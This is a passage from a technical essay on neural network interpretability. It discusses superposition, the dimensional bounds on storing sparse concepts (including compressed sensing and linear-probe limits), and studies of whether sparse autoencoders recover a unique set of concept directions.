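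If a representation only has to keep states distinct, one neuron is enough. For example, if three concepts add 1, 2 and 4 to a neuron's activation, their eight combinations produce eight different values, from 0 to 7. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) counts any one-to-one map from a concept's values to activations as representing the concept, and treats continuity as an additional property. By that standard, the neuron represents all eight states. But the second concept is present at 2, 3, 6 and 7 and absent at 0, 1, 4 and 5, so no single threshold can detect it. The value 3 (first and second concepts) is also next to 4 (third concept only), though these states differ in every concept. Each additional concept would require larger values or finer distinctions between them.

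### A thousand animals and fifty attributes

The number of concept directions in a layer can be a poor guide to what the layer holds, because the directions can be related. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, illustrated this with an imaginary language model that has directions for 1,000 animals, such as elephant, giraffe and parrot. All of these directions lie in a 50-dimensional subspace spanned by directions for 50 attributes, such as size and furriness. Each animal is a particular combination of attribute values. Some of the model's circuits (groups of connected units that do one job) read the animal directions, for example to look up facts about elephants. Others read the attribute directions, for example to infer that a furry animal in the room could be a problem for people with allergies. The size direction might also represent the size of houses and economies.

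The model uses 1,050 concepts in this example, but their directions span only 50 dimensions. If the matrix A has a column for each concept's direction, its rank is 50 and its kernel has 1,000 dimensions. There is one kernel dimension for each animal because an animal's direction minus the sum of its attributes' directions is zero. Researchers who count concepts by rank, as some have done in chess, would count 50 instead of 1,050.

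A sparse autoencoder is supposed to recover the strengths of the concepts that a model uses, and in this case no dictionary can. To see why, consider two attributes and one animal. Let size be (1, 0), furriness (0, 1) and elephant (0.8, −0.6), since elephants are large and have little fur. A text about an elephant produces the activation (0.8, −0.6). The inner products with the three directions are 1 for elephant, 0.8 for size and −0.6 for furriness, and these are the strengths that the circuits receive. If a dictionary used the same strengths as weights, it would rebuild the activation as

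1 × (0.8, −0.6) + 0.8 × (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0, 1) = (1.6, −1.2),

which is twice the right answer. The elephant and its attributes are two complete descriptions of one activation, so adding them counts it twice. Halving every weight fixes the sum but makes every strength wrong. A circuit that responds only to elephants would then seem to depend half on the elephant direction and half on the attributes.

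In Garg and colleagues' terms, each of the 1,050 concepts can be read linearly, apart from some interference. But the activation is not Az when z is the list of all 1,050 readings. The usual hypothesis, that activations are sums of concept directions, therefore assumes more than that each concept can be read linearly.

Critics replied that the attributes are the real units and "elephant" is only shorthand for a combination of them, so in this model an elephant and a rabbit with exactly the same attributes would be the same point. Bushnaq agreed that an animal doesn't exist here apart from its attributes, but answered that describing the model by attributes alone would make the circuits that look up animal facts very hard to recognise. The model can also represent a tiny elephant by adding the "tiny" direction to the elephant direction. The two directions would interfere by about 1/√50, or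 0.14, because the subspace has only 50 dimensions. He suggested that giving the animals another 50 dimensions with no meaningful structure would leave much the same problem.

The example is a thought experiment, so it shows that such a model is possible, not that trained models work this way. Bushnaq expects the situation to be common because different circuits have little reason to share one set of directions. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* describes a related mismatch. A sparse autoencoder with 500 dictionary vectors can closely approximate a one-dimensional curve in a ten-dimensional space, but the model need not use those vectors as features. Dictionary size is therefore no more reliable than a list of concept names for estimating dimension.

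### Why isomorphism says little

If human concepts needed exactly d dimensions, concept space and activation space would be isomorphic. This would not be a deep result, because any two real vector spaces of the same finite dimension are isomorphic. The proof, which Dartmouth's *Measuring injectivity and surjectivity* sums up as "map a basis to a basis", pairs the basis vectors of one space with those of the other in any order and extends the pairing to weighted sums. For example, the activation space of a three-neuron layer is isomorphic to the space of polynomials a + bx + cx², since the three numbers a, b and c determine each polynomial. Sheldon Axler suggests in his slides *Invertibility and Isomorphic Vector Spaces* thinking of an isomorphism as "a relabeling".

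If all we know is that some isomorphism exists, we know only that the dimensions match. An untrained network has the same activation space as a trained one of the same width, so human concepts would be isomorphic to both. An isomorphism could also pair "dog" with the direction that the network uses for "Tuesday". The isomorphism between the quotient space and the concept span is more informative because it comes from A, the map that the network uses. Lecture notes from Dartmouth similarly describe the theorem behind the quotient construction as "not that robust" in linear algebra.

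A useful map from human concepts to activations should first of all preserve similarity, giving similar vectors to concepts that people find alike. Linear maps don't guarantee this, since stretching one axis can change the angles between vectors. Rank also sets a limit, because vectors in R^d can reproduce a table of inner products between m concepts only if the table has rank at most d. The table for three entirely unrelated concepts has zeros everywhere off the diagonal and therefore rank 3, so a plane can't hold them at right angles under any inner product. The causal inner product of Park and colleagues can therefore make at most d concepts orthogonal to one another.

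People's actual judgments are less demanding than this, because people find many concepts alike. *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* (2025) found that the similarity between language models' neural activations for different concepts generally correlates with the similarity that people perceive. The correlation was weaker for the smallest model and did not differ among the larger ones. Such a correlation can hold even when the two measures differ on many individual pairs, so it is a much weaker finding than an embedding that preserves similarity.

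The map should also turn combining concepts into addition. Every linear map preserves sums of lists of strengths, but this is useful only if adding the lists matches what people mean by combining the concepts. In Bushnaq's model, adding "cute" to "rabbit" gives a text more cuteness than either concept would alone, because rabbits are already cute. He didn't find this strange, and said associations in his own mind seem to work the same way.

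Finally, each concept should be readable from the activation. Garg and colleagues put the probe vectors in the columns of a matrix B, so that the entries of BᵀA give how strongly each probe responds to each concept. Reading every concept perfectly at all strengths would require BᵀA to be the identity matrix, which has rank m. But BᵀA has rank at most d, because every reading is computed from the activation's d numbers. So when m exceeds d, some readings must be wrong for some combinations of strengths.

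Probes can still detect concepts despite these errors. In the 120-degree example, suppose we use each concept's representation vector as its own probe. The reading for the first concept is 1 when it occurs alone, 0.5 when it occurs with one other concept, and 0 or less when it is absent. A threshold of 0.25 correctly shows whether the concept is present in seven of the eight combinations, and fails only when all three concepts are present.

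## How a network can store more concepts than it has dimensions

In the 120-degree example, a two-neuron layer held three concepts, and simple thresholds detected them correctly in seven of the eight combinations. Interpretability researchers call it *superposition* when a layer stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles. This causes interference, where a probe for one concept also responds to others. Superposition can embed the concept states but not the full concept coordinate space, which does not fit. It works best when the states are sparse, meaning at most k of the m concepts are active at once.

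### The toy models

"Superposition" also has an older meaning. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1990 definition by Paul Smolensky, in which the representation of "A and B" is the sum of the representations of A and B. The newer meaning adds the claim that concepts outnumber dimensions. Templeton and colleagues trace this meaning to earlier studies of word embeddings. Elhage and colleagues then showed superposition in networks whose concepts they had invented and therefore knew exactly.

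Each input to these networks was a list of concept strengths. Each strength was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix compressed the list into fewer dimensions, and the network had to rebuild the original list from the result. To estimate each concept's strength, the network took the dot product of the compressed vector with that concept's representation vector, added a constant called a *bias*, and replaced negative results with zero (an operation known as *ReLU*).

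Without the ReLU, the networks kept only as many concepts as they had dimensions, however sparse the inputs were. With the ReLU, they did the same on dense inputs, but as the inputs became sparser they began to store extra concepts. At first they stored concepts in pairs whose vectors pointed in opposite directions. With five concepts in two dimensions, the vectors formed a regular pentagon.

One neuron can store two concepts with little error if they rarely occur together. Suppose their representation vectors are 1 and −1, so the activation is the strength of the first concept minus the strength of the second. The network can use ReLUs to read a positive activation as the strength of the first concept, and a negative activation, with its sign flipped, as the strength of the second. Both readings are exact unless both concepts are present. If both are present at strength 1, the activation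 is 0 and the network misses both. If each concept is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the other, this overlap occurs in one input in 10,000. By the formula in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), the ReLU readings then capture about 99% of each concept's variance, while the best linear reading captures only 50%, no matter how rare the concepts are.

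The 120-degree layer works similarly. When only the first concept is present, at strength t, the three representation vectors give readings of t, −t/2 and −t/2, and the ReLU sets the two erroneous negative readings to zero. Elhage and colleagues explain superposition as a balance between the benefit of storing another concept and the interference it causes. When inputs are sparse enough, nearly all the loss comes from inputs with a single active concept, and for those inputs the ReLU removes negative interference. A linear network can't remove interference this way, so the benefit of storing an extra concept never exceeds the harm from the interference.

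Elhage and colleagues thought the neat shapes were probably due in part to their particular setup, and that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) complicates premise 1. In its trained models, when a layer was narrow, the vectors for some concepts had appreciable length while others had almost none, even though all the concepts were statistically alike. Wider layers represented a larger share of the concepts, until every concept had a vector. Superposition therefore lets a network store more concepts, but a particular network may still leave some out.

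### Which sparse states stay distinct

For the states to embed, two different states must never produce the same activation. A matrix A keeps all k-sparse states distinct if and only if its kernel contains no nonzero vector with 2k or fewer nonzero entries. The lecture notes *Compressed Sensing* give a short proof. If two different k-sparse states x and z produce the same activation, then A(x − z) = 0, and x − z has at most 2k nonzero entries. Conversely, a nonzero kernel vector with at most 2k nonzero entries can be split into two parts with at most k nonzero entries each. Taking x as one part and z as the negative of the other gives two different k-sparse states with the same activation.

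In the 120-degree layer, the kernel vectors are the multiples of (1, 1, 1), so every nonzero kernel vector has three nonzero entries. States with at most one active concept pass the test because 2k is 2, which is less than three, so they stay distinct even if strengths can be negative. States with two active concepts fail because 2k is 4, which is why a cold text collided with a text about the other two concepts.

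If strengths can't be negative, the difference between two k-sparse states has at most k positive and at most k negative entries. The vector (1, 1, 1) has three positive entries, so that collision can no longer occur.

*Compressed Sensing* proves that if at most k concepts are active at once, 2k dimensions are enough for a layer to pass the test, however many concepts there are. Each concept gets its own positive number t and is represented by the vector (1, t, t², …, t²ᵏ⁻¹). Any 2k of these vectors are linearly independent, so the kernel contains no nonzero vector sparse enough to make two different combinations of at most k concepts produce the same activation. With ten concepts active at once, 20 dimensions would be enough for a billion concepts.

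Such a code would be useless in practice because a tiny disturbance could turn one concept into another. When k is 1, for example, the vectors are (1, t), and a million concepts with t between 0 and 1 might include neighbours at (1, 0.500000) and (1, 0.500001). To avoid this, the map should also roughly preserve the distances between states. Suppose it may change squared distances between k-sparse states by at most half. By the bound in *Compressed Sensing*, a million concepts with ten active then need at least 33 dimensions. The proof compares volumes. Very many sparse states lie far apart, so their images must also lie far apart, and a ball in d dimensions has room for only about 5.9^d such images.

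### Finding the active concepts

The field of *compressed sensing* studies how to recover a sparse list (one that is mostly zeros) from few measurements. Davenport, Duarte and colleagues, in *Introduction to Compressed Sensing*, credit its modern form to Candès, Romberg, Tao and Donoho. In a neural network, the d coordinates of the activation correspond to the measurements.

The standard recovery method, *basis pursuit*, picks the list of strengths with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that would produce the observed activation. In the 120-degree layer, any list of the form (1 + t, t, t) produces the activation (1, 0). The sum of absolute values is smallest at t = 0, which gives the correct answer, (1, 0, 0).

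Garg and colleagues compare what this method and linear probes can achieve. They state their bounds "up to order", meaning up to a constant factor that does not depend on m or k.

- **With any decoder**, a number of dimensions of order k log(m/k) suffices to recover every k-sparse state exactly.
- **With linear probes**, order k² log m suffices to read every strength to within a fixed error ε, for every k-sparse state with strengths between −1 and 1. Order (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary.

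With either a good decoder or linear probes, the number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of m, the total number of concepts, so the number of concepts can grow exponentially with the width of the layer. Doubling k, the number of active concepts, roughly doubles the dimensions needed with a good decoder but nearly quadruples them with linear probes.

Linear reading matters because each neuron in the next layer starts by computing a weighted sum of the activations. It then applies something like a bias and a ReLU, but Garg and colleagues proved that these change the lower bound by at most a constant factor. The ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, so if it can separate the texts that contain a concept from those that don't, a threshold on the linear reading can too. This is compatible with the one-neuron example, where the ReLU improved the estimates of strength,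 but a threshold would have been enough to tell whether a concept was present, as long as the two concepts did not occur together.

No linear probe can detect a concept in the 120-degree layer without error. The three representation vectors sum to zero, so any probe's responses to the three concepts must also sum to zero. If a probe responds to its own concept with more than 1 − ε and to each of the others with more than −ε, its responses sum to more than 1 − 3ε. Since that sum is zero, ε must be more than 1/3. Scaling each representation vector by 2/3 gives a probe that reaches this limit. When only one concept is present, its probe responds with 2/3 instead of 1, and the other two respond with −1/3 instead of 0. When two concepts are present, every error grows to 2/3.

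### Why order k² log m dimensions suffice

The proof uses nearly orthogonal vectors. Three directions in a plane cannot all be nearly perpendicular to one another, but a space with thousands of dimensions can hold an enormous number of directions that are. Garg and colleagues' argument has four steps.

1. *Use one vector per concept.* Give each concept a vector of length 1 and use it both to add the concept and to read it. The reading for a concept is then its true strength plus, for each other active concept, that concept's strength times the inner product of the two vectors.
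2. *Limit the overlap.* Suppose that no two vectors have an inner product larger than μ in size. At most k concepts are active, with strengths no larger than 1, so the error in any reading is at most kμ. An overlap of μ = ε/k keeps every error within ε.
3. *Choose the vectors at random.* Set each coordinate to 1/√d or −1/√d by a fair coin toss. Every vector then has length 1, and the inner product of two vectors is the average of d random signs. By a standard inequality due to Hoeffding, the chance that this average exceeds μ in size is at most 2 exp(−dμ²/2).
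4. *Count the pairs.* There are fewer than m²/2 pairs of concepts, so the chance that any pair overlaps too much is less than m² exp(−dμ²/2). If d is at least 4 ln(m)/μ², this is less than 1, and so some choice of signs must work.

Substituting μ = ε/k gives d = 4k² ln(m)/ε², which is of order k² log m for a fixed error. The factor k² comes from step 2, which assumes the worst case, where all the active concepts shift a reading in the same direction.

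### Why linear probes need nearly that many

A lower bound has to rule out every arrangement of vectors, including those in which a concept's probe vector differs from its representation vector, so showing that some representation vectors overlap is not enough. Garg and colleagues instead analyze the matrix of probe responses, BᵀA, whose rank is at most d. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1 for the readings to be accurate.

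The argument starts from Noga Alon's theorem that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank, because it is close to the identity matrix. So if d is too small, BᵀA must contain an off-diagonal entry larger than ε/k. The same is true of the submatrix for any group of at least m/(4k + 1) concepts, so every such group contains two concepts that interfere with each other.

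We can draw a graph with a point for each concept and a line between each interfering pair. Every large group of points includes a pair joined by a line, so Turán's theorem from graph theory implies that the graph has many lines. Averaging over the concepts then shows that some probe responds too strongly to at least 2k other concepts. At least k of these concepts produce responses of the same sign. If a text contains k such concepts at full strength and no others, the errors add up to more than ε. That contradicts the requirement that every reading be accurate, so d can't be that small.

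### A million concepts, ten at a time

Take a million concepts, at most ten active at once, and a permitted error of 0.1. The formula from the upper bound gives

d = 4 × 10² × ln(1,000,000) / 0.1² ≈ 553,000.

With 14 active concepts, the formula gives more than a million dimensions, although a million would be enough to give each concept its own dimension and avoid interference entirely. The formula gives only a sufficient number, and the lower bound contains an unspecified constant, so it doesn't provide a figure for this case. The Welch bound, which Shi and colleagues review, gives the smallest possible value for the largest overlap among m vectors in d dimensions. It implies that if step 2 is the only guarantee, at least about 10,000 dimensions are needed, however the vectors are arranged.

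A larger error may be tolerable. An error below 0.5 is enough to tell whether a concept is absent or present at strength 1, and the formula then gives about 22,000 dimensions. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the formula guarantees this accuracy for only four active concepts.

But the worst case is very rare. The errors from random vectors are as likely to be positive as negative, so they mostly cancel. Two random directions in d dimensions have a typical inner product of size 1/√d, and k independent errors of that size add up to about √(k/d). For ten errors in 4,096 dimensions, this is √(10/4,096), or about 0.05.

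A typical error of 0.05 does not mean that all million readings are accurate. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 4% of them exceed 0.1, which is roughly 40,000 false or distorted readings for a single text. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, derived a bound that covers all the readings at once. For a set of active concepts fixed in advance, without noise, every error stays below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

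d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

The number of dimensions this bound requires grows with k rather than k². For an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 1%, it is about 38,000. With 4,096 dimensions, the errors for all million concepts stay below about 0.31, which is small enough to tell whether each concept is present.

| Requirement for a million concepts, ten active | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Different states give different activations | 20 suffice |
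| Squared distances between states change by at most half | at least 33 |
| All linear readings within 0.1, for a given state, with 99% probability | about 38,000 suffice |
| All linear readings within 0.1, for every state | about 553,000 suffice |
| A separate dimension for each concept | 1,000,000 |

The jump from 33 to tens of thousands comes mostly from reading the concepts with fixed linear probes, not from a lack of room in the activation. Specifying which ten concepts out of a million are present takes only about 178 bits, and 4,096 numbers can hold far more than that even at low precision.

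### What the numbers show about real models

More than ten concepts may be active at once. Templeton and colleagues found that fewer than 300 dictionary vectors were active per token on average. Suppose that 300 of a million concepts were active, each at strength 1, in a layer with 4,096 dimensions and random directions. The typical error would be √(300/4,096), or 0.27. About 3% of the inactive concepts would then read above 0.5, producing some 32,000 false positives compared with 300 active concepts. Stronger signals would not help, since Vompa notes that scaling the activation scales the interference by the same factor.

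The states themselves would still be distinct. Random directions are almost certain to keep all states apart as long as 2k is at most d, which here allows up to 2,048 active concepts. So a layer could hold the information without a single linear step being able to extract all of it. Real networks also have several ways to avoid the problem:

- They don't need to read every concept at once. Garg and colleagues note that the next layer has only as many linear probes as it has neurons.
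- They can read over several steps. Vompa cites a proof that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can carry out iterative decoding of the kind used in compressed sensing. A standard sparse autoencoder takes a single step, so it might miss concepts that the model can use.
- They can choose directions to suit the concepts. Concepts that rarely occur together can share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions. Concepts that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can overlap and reinforce each other, although this may make "Christmas in July" harder to represent.

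Bounds for random vectors therefore don't establish how many concepts a trained network stores, but they show that having fewer dimensions than concepts doesn't in itself prevent a network from storing them. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) finds that the number of concepts a layer can hold is exponential in d/k, but depends heavily on how the concepts are read. When detecting whether several concepts occur together, setting the bias at the midpoint can reduce the number from m to the fourth root of m.

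Computing new concepts from existing ones can also require more neurons than storing them. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit on networks that detect chosen pairs of concepts. A layer of d neurons can represent exponentially many such outputs, but if a network of fixed depth and precision must be able to compute any selection of them, the number of outputs can be at most of order d²/log d. This limit applies to a whole family of tasks, so a network built for one particular task might exceed it.

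Researchers have tried to measure superposition in trained models. In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) compared the token vectors of dozens of open language models and estimated the largest overlap each model allows between unrelated tokens. This limit was below 0.1 for most of the wider models and above 0.2 for a second group of generally narrower ones. Guha hypothesises that concept directions obey the same limit as token vectors. Random vectors are nearly orthogonal before any training, so small overlaps alone are weak evidence that a model has organised its concepts well.

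*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) offers more indirect evidence. In its toy model, when many concepts share the dimensions, the loss falls in inverse proportion to the width. This fits the geometry, because the squared overlap of two random directions in d dimensions averages 1/d. Shi and colleagues report a fitted exponent of 0.91 for open language models, close to the predicted 1. However, the comparison treats tokens as the basic concepts, and they conclude that it does not identify the mechanism by which loss falls throughout the network.

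The overlap between pairs of concepts seems to depend more on a layer's width than on the number of concepts. If 100,000 concepts had random directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, each concept's largest overlap with another would be about 0.16. With a hundred million times as many concepts (ten trillion) in a layer about eleven times as wide (8,192 dimensions), the largest overlap would be only about 0.08.

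### What embeds is not a vector space

The concept coordinate space cannot be embedded in activation space, as step 5 of the counting argument concludes, but the sparse concept states can be, under suitable conditions on A. If we fix any ten concepts and vary their strengths, the resulting states form a ten-dimensional subspace of R^m, which the matrix A maps to a ten-dimensional subspace of activation space. A different choice of ten concepts gives a different subspace. The set of all 10-sparse states is the union of these subspaces rather than a single linear space, and for a million concepts there are about 3 × 10^53 of them.

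A union of subspaces is usually not a subspace. In the 120-degree layer with one active concept, the states form three lines through the origin of the plane, or three half-lines if strengths can't be negative. The sum of a point on one line and a point on another generally lies on none of them. The set of 10-sparse states isn't a subspace either, so it has no dimension in the sense that steps 4 and 5 require, even though each of its pieces is ten-dimensional and together they span R^m.

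Some interpretability researchers describe activation space as "spiky" for this reason. The activations a network should produce lie on thin sheets through the origin, and most of the space between the sheets corresponds to no sparse state. The point halfway between two activations combines the concepts of both at half strength, so it may have twice the usual number of concepts. Adding a steering vector can also move an activation off the sheets, unless the vector is itself a sum of a few concept directions. The limit on active concepts is probably soft, with perhaps 80 to 120 active instead of exactly 100. This would make the sheets thicker, but most of the space would still lie outside them.

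If this picture is right, a probe for one concept should pick up little more than interference on most tokens and give a high value only when the concept is present. But researchers typically see sizeable probe scores on most tokens. The probes may be mixing several concepts, the concepts may be present more often than their names suggest, or activations may be less sparse than the theory assumes. Models also often tolerate small disturbances to their activations, which is similarly puzzling because most disturbances should push an activation off the sheets.

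## Whether a network has one definite set of concept directions

The thin sheets and the axes of the concept coordinate space both depend on a list of concept directions. With a different list, different activations would count as sparse, and the sheets would lie elsewhere. If people wrote the list themselves, the axes would reflect human vocabulary and might have little to do with how the network works. We could instead get the list from the network, but only if something about the network makes one list right and the others wrong.

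Different sets of concept directions can reproduce the same activations. Suppose that in a two-neuron layer, texts about cycling produce multiples of (1, 0), texts about France produce multiples of (0, 1), texts about the Tour de France produce multiples of (0.8, 0.6), and no text is about more than one of the three. With all three directions, each text needs only one. The cycling and France directions alone also reproduce every activation, but texts about the Tour then need both, since (0.8, 0.6) = 0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 1).

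### The theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues argue that we can use sparsity to choose between such lists. They assume that every activation exactly equals Az, with at most K concepts active and no negative strengths, and that A maps different sparse states to well-separated activations. They call the M directions in A *atomic*.

They proved that any list that keeps its own sparse states distinct and reproduces every activation must allow at least K directions per input. If such a list has the same M and K as the atomic list, it is the atomic list in a different order. If it has fewer than M directions, it must use at least 2K of them for some input. In the Tour example, M is 3 and K is 1, and the shorter list needs two directions for the Tour. Longer lists are always possible, so the atomic list is unique only among lists this short and sparse.

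The proof assumes that every combination of K concepts occurs in some input, at strengths that vary freely. Human concepts don't satisfy this, since no text is about a dog without being about an animal. Suppose the animal direction is (1, 0) and the dog direction is (0, 1), so that a text with animal at strength 3 and dog at strength 2 produces the activation (3, 2). If the dog direction were (−1, 1) instead, animal at strength 5 and dog at strength 2 would produce the same activation, because 5 × (1, 0) + 2 × (−1, 1) = (3, 2). Both concepts are active in the same texts either way, so Peng and colleagues treat the two descriptions as equivalent. But the direction of "dog" remains unsettled, since it is at 90 degrees to "animal" in one description and at 135 degrees in the other.

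The sparsest list may also differ from the one the network uses. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, by Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A blue square takes two directions from a list of six, with one for each colour and each shape, but only one from a list of nine, with one for each coloured shape. If a colour and its shape always have equal strength, both lists reproduce every activation, and the uniqueness theorem selects the nine coloured shapes as the atoms because they use half as many directions per input. Yet later layers might read colour and shape separately. The essay *Or, partly against discussion about generic “features” in mechanistic interpretability* describes a spectrum of features from memorised inputs, through cases into which inputs fall, to the primitives of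 the network's computation. The coloured shapes are cases on that spectrum, and the theorem does not distinguish cases from primitives.

### Tests on two embedding models

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary is probably much smaller than the full set of atoms, so Peng and colleagues also worked out what an undersized dictionary should contain. Their *recovery principle* applies to a dictionary of m entries that has the right sparsity and nearly the smallest possible error. Such a dictionary contains a close match for every atom whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all the atoms outside the m most common.

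The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², it covers a number of atoms of order √m. For a dictionary of 131,072 entries that is about 360, if the unspecified constant is 1. Simulated dictionaries recovered a much larger share. The principle leads to three predictions:

- **Size.** Many entries in a small dictionary have matches in every larger dictionary trained on the same data.
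- **Data.** Dictionaries trained on different texts share the atoms that are common in both.
- **Hierarchy.** A large enough dictionary contains both a general concept and its special cases, even if a medium-sized one has lost the general concept.

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two *embedding models*, which turn a whole text into a single vector for uses such as search. The models were Google's gemini-embedding-2, with 3,072 dimensions, and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, with 4,096. The researchers trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on vectors from 90 million texts and counted two entries as a match if the cosine between them was at least 0.7.

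In the dictionaries with 4,096 entries, 73% of the Gemini entries and 69% of the Nemotron entries had a match in every one of the five larger dictionaries. To test the data prediction, the researchers trained dictionaries on different collections, such as one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded it, and between 26% and 59% of the entries matched. As a baseline, they used *principal components*, the perpendicular directions along which a set of activations varies most. Usually none of these matched across collections, and never more than 15% did. Principal components shift easily when the data change, so they are a fairly easy baseline to beat, but the comparison does suggest that the overlap between dictionaries isn't just a result of similar texts.

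A cosine of 0.7 is a loose standard for calling two directions the same, since they can be about 45 degrees apart. Two random directions in thousands of dimensions almost never match this closely, but a direction that mixes several concepts can match the direction for one of them. One entry in a 2,048-entry Gemini dictionary combined 0.85 of the direction for inputs beginning with "ab" with 0.36 of the direction for inputs beginning with "a". Its cosine with the pure "ab" direction is about 0.85, so it would count as a match. When Peng and colleagues compared entries by the inputs that activated them instead of by their directions, the persistent share fell to 60% for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron.

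This mixed entry is an example of *feature splitting*, in which a general entry in a small dictionary is replaced by several specific ones in a larger dictionary. The same 2,048-entry dictionary still had an entry for "a", but that entry responded to only 24% of the inputs beginning with "ab", compared with 95% for the "a" entry in the largest dictionary.

Peng and colleagues explain the loss and return with the example of pets. A dictionary with room for one pet entry does best with a blend that responds to all pets. With two entries, it does best with "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no entry responds to every pet. With three, it can hold pet, dog and cat separately. In the experiment, the temporary loss of "a" disappeared when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use as many entries per input as the largest one. So splitting may come mainly from too strict a limit on active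 entries, not from dictionary size.

These results are only indirect evidence about the internal layers of language models. An embedding is the model's final output, so no later layer uses it. Training also gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors, which favours a stable set of topics. An internal layer has a vector for every token, which must contain whatever later layers need, including grammar, position and intermediate results. Peng and colleagues call the *residual stream*, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to, a natural next place to test the theory.

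### Dictionaries that disagree

Other researchers had already compared dictionaries for internal layers, with less encouraging results. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the *seed*, which sets the initial random weights. They matched each entry in one dictionary with one entry in the other and counted the two as shared if their encoder vectors and their decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

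In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders with different seeds on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each dictionary entry reappeared. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) instead varied the amount of training data and compared the results with a dictionary trained on 500 million tokens.

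| Source | Model and dictionary size | What differed | Entries that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Two embedding models, 4,096 | Size (against all larger dictionaries) | About 70% |
| Peng and colleagues | Two embedding models, 16,384 | Training texts | 26–59% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, 32,768 | Seed | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,072 | Seed | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 | Seed | 52% in at least 95% of the other runs; 10% in at most 5% |
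| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, 16,384 | 50 million tokens against 500 million | 29% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the matching rules and the types of autoencoder differ. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as dictionaries grew. This is consistent with the atomic theory, because the number of atoms guaranteed by the recovery principle grows more slowly than the dictionary, so the guaranteed share shrinks too. Longer training raised the overlap but doesn't seem to remove the disagreement. When Gerasimov and colleagues extended training to 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the entries still almost never reappeared.

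An unmatched entry can still be meaningful. One of Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries had an entry for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The entry assigned as its match in the other dictionary responded to a few characters inside longer words. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the entries in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the others. So a single dictionary leaves out many concepts that another run would have found.

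Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable entries had relatively little effect on the model. Many responded to spelling patterns, such as words starting with "wr". Removing the unstable entries changed the reconstruction and the model's predictions only slightly, while removing far fewer stable entries did much more damage. Individual unstable entries rarely reappeared, but the subspace they spanned did.

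They reproduced this effect with synthetic data whose true directions they knew. They spread eighty directions through a 32-dimensional space and put twenty more in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the eighty almost perfectly with every random seed. Entries for the twenty reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of vectors describe the same plane about equally well. Bushnaq's thousand animals in a 50-dimensional subspace would probably pose the same problem. In such cases the concept span is definite, but the concept coordinate space has no definite set of axes.

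Stability can also show whether a dictionary reflects what a network has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable entries collapsed, although automatically written explanations of the entries could still score well. The stable half of the trained network's dictionary is therefore good evidence that an internal layer has some preferred directions.

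None of this settles whether a complete list exists. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the training objective, which has many local optima, so two runs could both miss a list that exists. Ghosh and colleagues proved that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data eventually agree, but one of their conditions is that all the best dictionaries for the training objective contain the same entries, which already assumes a definite list.

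*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that neurons and sparse-autoencoder entries are both the wrong units. It defines atoms with a different inner product and describes a method that finds much more stable units in Gemma and Llama models. If the paper is right, there may be a definite list of units that ordinary sparse autoencoders don't find.

### Entries made of other entries

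Leask and colleagues looked for a list of concept directions that is unique, complete and *atomic*, meaning that no entry breaks down into others. They trained eight dictionaries on a layer of GPT-2, with sizes from 768 to 98,304 entries, and moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some duplicated what the small dictionary already had and made its reconstructions worse. Others improved the reconstructions, which showed that the small dictionary was incomplete. Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest.

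To test whether the entries of a large dictionary can be broken down further, researchers trained another sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 entries of one dictionary. It had to rebuild each entry from about four of 2,304 vectors. The entry for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The 2,304 vectors resembled the entries of similarly sized dictionaries trained directly on the activations. But they captured only 55% of the variance of the larger dictionary's vectors, so the larger entries are not just sums of these parts.

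Both groups attribute such compound entries to the pressure for sparsity. Leask and colleagues doubt that training larger dictionaries alone will lead to a single correct list, and advise choosing a size to suit the task. Peng and colleagues, however, expect compounds to separate into atoms once a dictionary is large enough and can use enough entries per input. The GPT-2 dictionaries had about 40 active entries per token on average, while the largest embedding dictionaries had 128 per text. Nobody knows the right number of active entries for either kind of model, so it is hard to say whether the GPT-2 result counts against the atomic theory.

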